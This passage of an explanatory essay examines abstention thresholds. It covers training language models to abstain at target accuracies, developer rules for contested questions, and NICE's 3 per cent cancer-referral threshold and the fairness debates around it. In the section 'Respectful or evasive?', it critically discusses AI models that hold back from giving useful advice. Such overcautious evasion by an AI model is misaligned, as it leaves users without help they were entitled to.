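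The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This preserved the difference between targets, but let the very large penalties at high targets dominate training. So they scaled down the rewards at high targets, a little at first and more as training went on. As with Chow's rule, scaling all the rewards for a given target equally doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining.

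When the researchers raised the target accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent, a small model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19 per cent of questions to about 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still below the highest target. A larger model came closer to the targets overall, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, its accuracy fell short by an average of 37 percentage points.

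All of these tests used questions in mathematics, science or general knowledge that have an answer key. The training depends on the key to determine which answers to penalise. The kidney choices have no such key. If developers used people's choices as the key, the model would only predict those choices, like the program trained on doctors' decisions. With a confidence target of 80 per cent, it would follow its target perfectly by answering the question where 54 of 60 people chose the same patient, even though most people avoided making that choice by flipping a coin when they could.

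Training on coin flips instead would teach a model to predict indecision, but the model may learn how often to hold back without learning when, as the attempt to fine-tune the four open models showed. Even accurate predictions wouldn't show whether people were undecided because their values conflicted, because the difference between the options was small or because they wanted to avoid blame.

### What do developers tell their models to do?

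Besides using training examples, developers publish rules about how their models should handle contested questions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, included "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

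These rules don't tell a model to avoid the subject. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists two others from the 2025 version: no topic is off limits unless a separate safety rule excludes it, and the model should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI doesn't expect the defaults to suit everyone, and that users or developers can override some of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a later update to the spec, in August, that clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records another in October.

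Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar default. Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions. If asked directly, it may decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. By contrast, when OpenAI tests ChatGPT for political bias, it counts it as a fault if the model acts as though it has political opinions of its own, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a news article from October 2025. OpenAI also checks for one-sided coverage and for replies that amplify a user's emotional language.

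The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias". This is a real gap, because a rule about contested questions needs a way to identify them. Since disagreement is so common, a developer has to decide how much of it makes a question contested and whose disagreement counts. An instruction to be objective leaves that decision to the people who write the training examples and grade the answers.

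Models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used other language models to grade the replies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions, so presenting several opinions is not enough to make a reply neutral.

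### Respectful or evasive?

The best reason for a model to hold back is that the user will live with the decision and may weigh the harms differently. A model's priorities can be arbitrary in ways the user cannot know about. When Dickerson and colleagues varied age, drinking and general health, both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker. Two people who asked different models for advice could get opposite answers, and both might sound authoritative.

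Scale adds to the concern because a popular model can push millions of people in the same direction, while a friend with strong opinions influences only a few. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a single confident recommendation can hide reasonable disagreement and make a decision harder to challenge. They suggest that models show several plausible recommendations and that designers record abstentions so people can review them.

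A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* objects that institutions often present both sides to avoid looking biased, and considers this inadequate when the stakes are high. The commenter wants models to separate facts from values instead. A model could then correct a false claim about a vaccine while leaving open how much risk a parent should accept.

Leaving things out also involves a value judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* points out that, under the 2025 rules, someone can ask ChatGPT for help starting a tobacco company without getting unprompted ethical questions. Mentioning lung cancer might annoy the user, but omitting it still reflects a judgement about what matters to the request. Even if a model declines to state its priorities, they may still affect which facts it mentions or which option it describes first.

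Holding back is most clearly evasive when it deprives someone of help they could have had. Suppose a woman asks whether her frail father should move into a care home. A list of pros and cons would give her little new information. A better reply would explain how likely he is to fall in either place, then tell her that the home is the better choice if his safety matters most, and that paid carers are better if he cares more about staying in his own house. The family would still decide which matters more. If the father can't safely be left alone and the family can't afford carers at night, the care home may be the better choice whichever they prioritise, and the model should say so.

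## What makes an abstention threshold principled?

An abstention threshold is principled if it follows from reasons that would apply to similar cases and that its designers can state to the people affected. For example, the family choosing a care home could ask why the model gives firm advice in some situations and holds back in others, and the model's developer might answer that it holds back only when the choice depends on the family's own priorities. A threshold is ad hoc if someone set it for convenience, from habit or to avoid blame, for instance because the developer found that holding back causes fewer complaints.

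You can't tell from the number alone whether a threshold is principled. Suppose two hospitals let a program report on a scan only when it is at least 95 per cent confident, and refer the rest. One kept the supplier's default setting. The other decided that 20 referrals are as bad as one wrong report, which gives 95 per cent under Chow's rule. If referrals then become half as bad, the hospital that did the calculation has a reason to raise its threshold to 97.5 per cent. The other hospital has no basis for deciding whether to change its own. A useful test is therefore to ask what would make the designers change the number.

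Practical limits can be good reasons for a threshold. A clinic with ten specialist appointments a day may set its threshold to fill them, if it is willing to tell patients so and would refer more people once it had more appointments. A doctor who refers everybody to avoid lawsuits could hardly give patients that reason. Many thresholds are set for both kinds of reason. For example, convenience explains why limits for premature babies are set in whole weeks, but not why a particular week was chosen.

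### Why does it matter?

A stated threshold can help ensure that patients at equal risk get equal treatment, as cancer referrals in England show. Most patients there first see a family doctor, who must decide whom to send for urgent investigation. The guideline that NICE replaced in 2015 used various risk levels, so two patients with the same chance of cancer could get different advice depending on which cancer their symptoms suggested. Under the new guideline's threshold, if at least 3 per cent of patients with certain symptoms turn out to have cancer, the doctor should normally defer the case by arranging an urgent referral or scan.

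A numerical threshold also makes the value judgement behind it explicit. At a risk of exactly 3 per cent, doctors refer 97 people without cancer for every three who have it. That makes sense if failing to refer someone with cancer is about 32 times as bad as referring someone without it. At a threshold of 5 per cent, the ratio would be 19. Patients and surgeons can argue about whether 32 is too high, which they couldn't do if each doctor relied on private judgement.

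People can also trace responsibility. If a patient with a 2 per cent risk turns out to have cancer, a doctor who followed the guideline did not misjudge the case, and any complaint about the threshold should go to the people who set it. But citing the guideline can become another way to avoid blame.

Finally, errors are easier to find in a written rule than in thousands of separate decisions. In the kidney study, Pollack and colleagues point out that clinicians could check the system's 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys. A reviewer might notice, for example, that a rule depends on the donor being less than 65 centimetres tall, when the medically important fact may be that the donor was under two years old.

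### Four conditions for a fair decision

A threshold can treat everyone alike and still be bad, so designers also have to justify the number. The best-known proposal is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed for health care decisions. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, writes that some countries first appointed commissions to write principles for rationing care, but the principles were too general to settle real cases. People who disagree about how much priority to give the sickest patients may still agree on a fair way to decide. Daniels describes three conditions for a fair process: publicity, relevance and revision. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, lists a fourth, enforcement. The cancer threshold meets some of these conditions better than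 others.

Publicity requires decision-makers to publish their reasons as well as their decisions. NICE explains that its guideline group wanted a figure below 5 per cent to improve diagnosis, and chose 3 per cent after considering the financial and clinical costs of referring more people. It also lists exceptions, including a lower threshold for children and none for tests that family doctors routinely order, such as chest X-rays. But the same explanation would support 2 or 4 per cent equally well. Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* criticises the panel for giving no cogent argument for applying 3 per cent to simple combinations of symptoms instead of using a more sophisticated assessment of risk.

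The relevance condition allows only reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited money. Earlier diagnosis and cost qualify, but a doctor's fear of lawsuits does not. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* applies the condition to a programme for managing waiting times in Ontario, where most panels fell short because they relied on similar reasons but made no attempt to state them explicitly or apply them consistently.

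But relevance doesn't determine how much each reason should count, so it would allow a threshold of either 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Badano argues that committees then have to weigh the reasons by intuition, which they can't explain to others, so custom and vested interests can decide the outcome unnoticed. Publishing the implied ratio, such as 32 to 1, would partly answer this serious objection, because outsiders could compare it with other ratios the same body has accepted.

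People must also be able to challenge a decision and get it revised. In 2019 NICE proposed to leave the cancer guideline unchanged and invited comments for two weeks. NICE's *Appendix B* records the replies. The Association of Breast Surgery complained that rising referrals were diverting resources from treatment to diagnosis, and asked which symptoms family doctors could safely manage themselves. NICE answered that the 3 per cent figure was a pragmatic one reached by consensus, and didn't change it. A local health body in Stockport complained that the advice on whom to give a stool test for bowel cancer had become vague, and NICE agreed to restore a list of low-risk symptoms. The consultation therefore led NICE to clarify an instruction, but not to reconsider how it balanced missed cancers against crowded clinics.

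Enforcement means that someone holds the decision-makers to the other three conditions. It applies to NICE's conduct, not to whether doctors follow the guideline. Without it, a public body can stop consulting when consultation becomes awkward. For instance, when ministers took control of NICE's cost threshold, they also released NICE from its duty to consult on the changes they order.

### Agreeing on a number without agreeing why

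A group can publish its reasons for a threshold without agreeing on them, because people can support the same threshold for different reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and agree that it applies to a particular driver, without sharing a theory of punishment. Similarly, one member of a guideline group might support a 3 per cent threshold because it is good value for money, and another because patients at that level of risk have a right to prompt investigation.

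*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Its main example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged the commission's seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserve, and others wanted the sentences that would best deter crime. The members disagreed about the ranking, and nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. So the commission started from average past sentences and gave specific reasons where it departed from them. Similarly, a cancer panel that can't agree on the value of early diagnosis might still agree that a smoker who coughs up blood needs an urgent scan.

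Agreements of this kind save time. They also make defeat easier to accept, because the side that loses a decision isn't told that its whole view of justice is wrong. But Sunstein concedes that the commission may have copied ignorance or prejudice from past sentences.

An incompletely theorised agreement is a good way to start using a threshold, but it can also break down when circumstances change, so it is a poor guide to revising the threshold. Suppose a new test halves the harm and cost of investigating someone who doesn't have cancer. The member who wanted value for money now favours a threshold of about 1.5 per cent, while the one who appealed to patients' rights sees no reason to change it.

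### If values are disputed, isn't the threshold disputed too?

The two people in the clinic who count a missed disease as 10 and as 4 could agree to refer every patient they disagree about. But the person who says 4 will think this rule refers too many patients, and may reject it. If disagreement about values is a reason to abstain, it also seems to be a reason to abstain from adopting the rule, and then from adopting any rule for settling the dispute over that rule. In *The ethical canary*, Charlton and DiStefano (2024) raise the same difficulty for fair procedures, since people can reasonably disagree about what makes a procedure fair.

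The clinic can't avoid the problem by abstaining at every level, because patients keep arriving and the default outcome still affects them. It has to stop at some rule that somebody rejects. Its choice is principled if it has better reasons to stop at that rule than at another.

Daniels replies that people agree more easily on a procedure than on principles. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial. We can accept a verdict of "not guilty" as legitimate, meaning that the right people reached it in the right way, even if we think it is wrong. This works best when nobody can predict which side the procedure will favour. If a hospital requires unanimity before it treats a patient, everyone knows that the rule helps opponents of treatment. The choice of committee members also matters. Daniels cites a study of committees on new medical technologies in which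 one committee's single lay member was less effective than another's three. Charlton and DiStefano point out that a fair procedure can still produce a bad result.

Another reply is that a threshold can be provisional. People who dislike it may accept it for three years if they know that someone will then review it. Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that dissent is feedback, a sign that a rule needs amending. NICE already works partly in this way. Its January 2026 draft, *Suspected cancer*, proposed new age and blood-test thresholds for suspected ovarian cancer and recommended research on them.

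But a threshold can limit the evidence available for reviewing it. NICE's *Rationale and impact* explains that every study of thresholds for PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, used patients whom doctors had already referred. Such studies reveal little about the people whom doctors didn't refer. A review also comes too late for a patient whose cancer spreads before it happens. And no study can establish how bad a needless referral is compared with a missed cancer.

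The disagreement may also be too small to matter. If one doctor wants a threshold of 3 per cent and another wants 4, they differ only about patients whose risk is between the two, and a clinic that sees few such patients can pick either. But many patients may fall in that range, because cancer is rare among people who visit a family doctor. Disputes about the rule for abstaining can have larger effects. In the kidney panel, requiring nine votes out of ten instead of all ten cut the undecided range by more than half.

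So the regress has no stopping point that everyone must accept, but some stopping points are better than others. Charlton and DiStefano suggest checking whether an institution's general values, principles, standards and individual judgements are consistent with one another. A lasting conflict between them is a warning sign, though a consistent institution can still be immoral.

NICE's exception for chest X-rays passes this check. An X-ray is cheaper than an hour with a specialist, so the same weighting of harms supports ordering one when the risk of cancer is lower. A single referral threshold for so many kinds of cancer is harder to justify. If a few weeks' delay can be fatal for one cancer but makes little difference for another, the same weighting supports a lower threshold for the first.

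### The case for discretion

Defenders of professional judgement can reply that no set of thresholds, however carefully adjusted, would be enough. Moral particularists hold that a consideration can favour an option in one case and count against it in another. Prolonging life is usually a reason to give a treatment, but it may be a reason to withhold the treatment when a dying patient wants the suffering to end. If particularists are right, a threshold on a single quantity will sometimes give the wrong answer even when that quantity is measured perfectly.

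Sunstein discusses an American statute that set a minimum sentence of 30 years for using certain guns in a drug crime. The Supreme Court applied it to a man who had offered to trade such a gun for cocaine. Sunstein thinks the sentence should not have applied, because Congress plausibly had quite different cases in mind. He defends a view of fairness in which people should be able to argue that their case differs in a relevant way and get an answer.

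A number can also seem more precise than it is. The 3 per cent figure is an average for people with the same symptoms, and a particular patient's risk may be much higher or lower. A family doctor may worry because a man who never complains has come in twice in a month, even though no list of symptoms includes this. Cancer Research UK advises doctors to follow national guidelines where appropriate and also use their "clinical judgment or gut feeling".

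These are good reasons not to apply a cut-off mechanically, but weaker reasons for having none. Sunstein points out that even a judgement about one case depends on reasons that also apply to other cases. A doctor who refers the man because he never complains should consider doing the same for the next patient like him.

Discretion can also conceal unfairness. American organ procurement organisations use their own judgement when they offer a kidney out of sequence. Pollack and colleagues cite research that found socioeconomic differences among the people who received such kidneys. These differences don't prove bias, but without a stated rule it is hard to tell whether the organisations had good reasons for their decisions.

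### Departing from the rule with reasons

A middle course is to let a rule flag cases but allow people to depart from it if they give a reason. Under NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), doctors must take the recommendations fully into account, alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values, but they don't have to apply them. A committee can also make a rule less firm when the evidence is very uncertain, as NICE did for prostate cancer when it advised doctors to consider referral above the PSA thresholds rather than telling them to refer.

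Recording the reasons would help improve the rule. In the 2019 consultation, the charity Sarcoma UK objected to the word "unexplained" in the criteria for referral, because patients with sarcoma, a rare cancer, often first get a wrong explanation for their symptoms. NICE replied that it expected doctors to use their clinical judgement. A record of departures would show whether they do. If many doctors referred patients despite an earlier explanation, and some of those patients had cancer, NICE would have grounds to change the wording.

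A doctor has good reason to depart from the threshold when they know that a patient's risk differs from the average, or that the patient fears a missed cancer much more, or much less, than an unnecessary scan. But a doctor who thinks 32 to 1 is the wrong ratio should say so at the next consultation on the ratio. If every doctor could use their own ratio, patients with the same risk and the same wishes would again get different treatment.

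Written reasons take time, and busy staff may copy the same phrase into every file. Fear of blame may also push departures in one direction. A doctor who does not refer a patient with a 4 per cent risk may be blamed for a missed cancer, while one who refers a patient with a 2 per cent risk will rarely be blamed for a longer queue. If so, the threshold doctors actually use will drift below 3 per cent without anyone deciding that it should. To detect this, the health service would have to count departures in both directions and ask for reasons in both.
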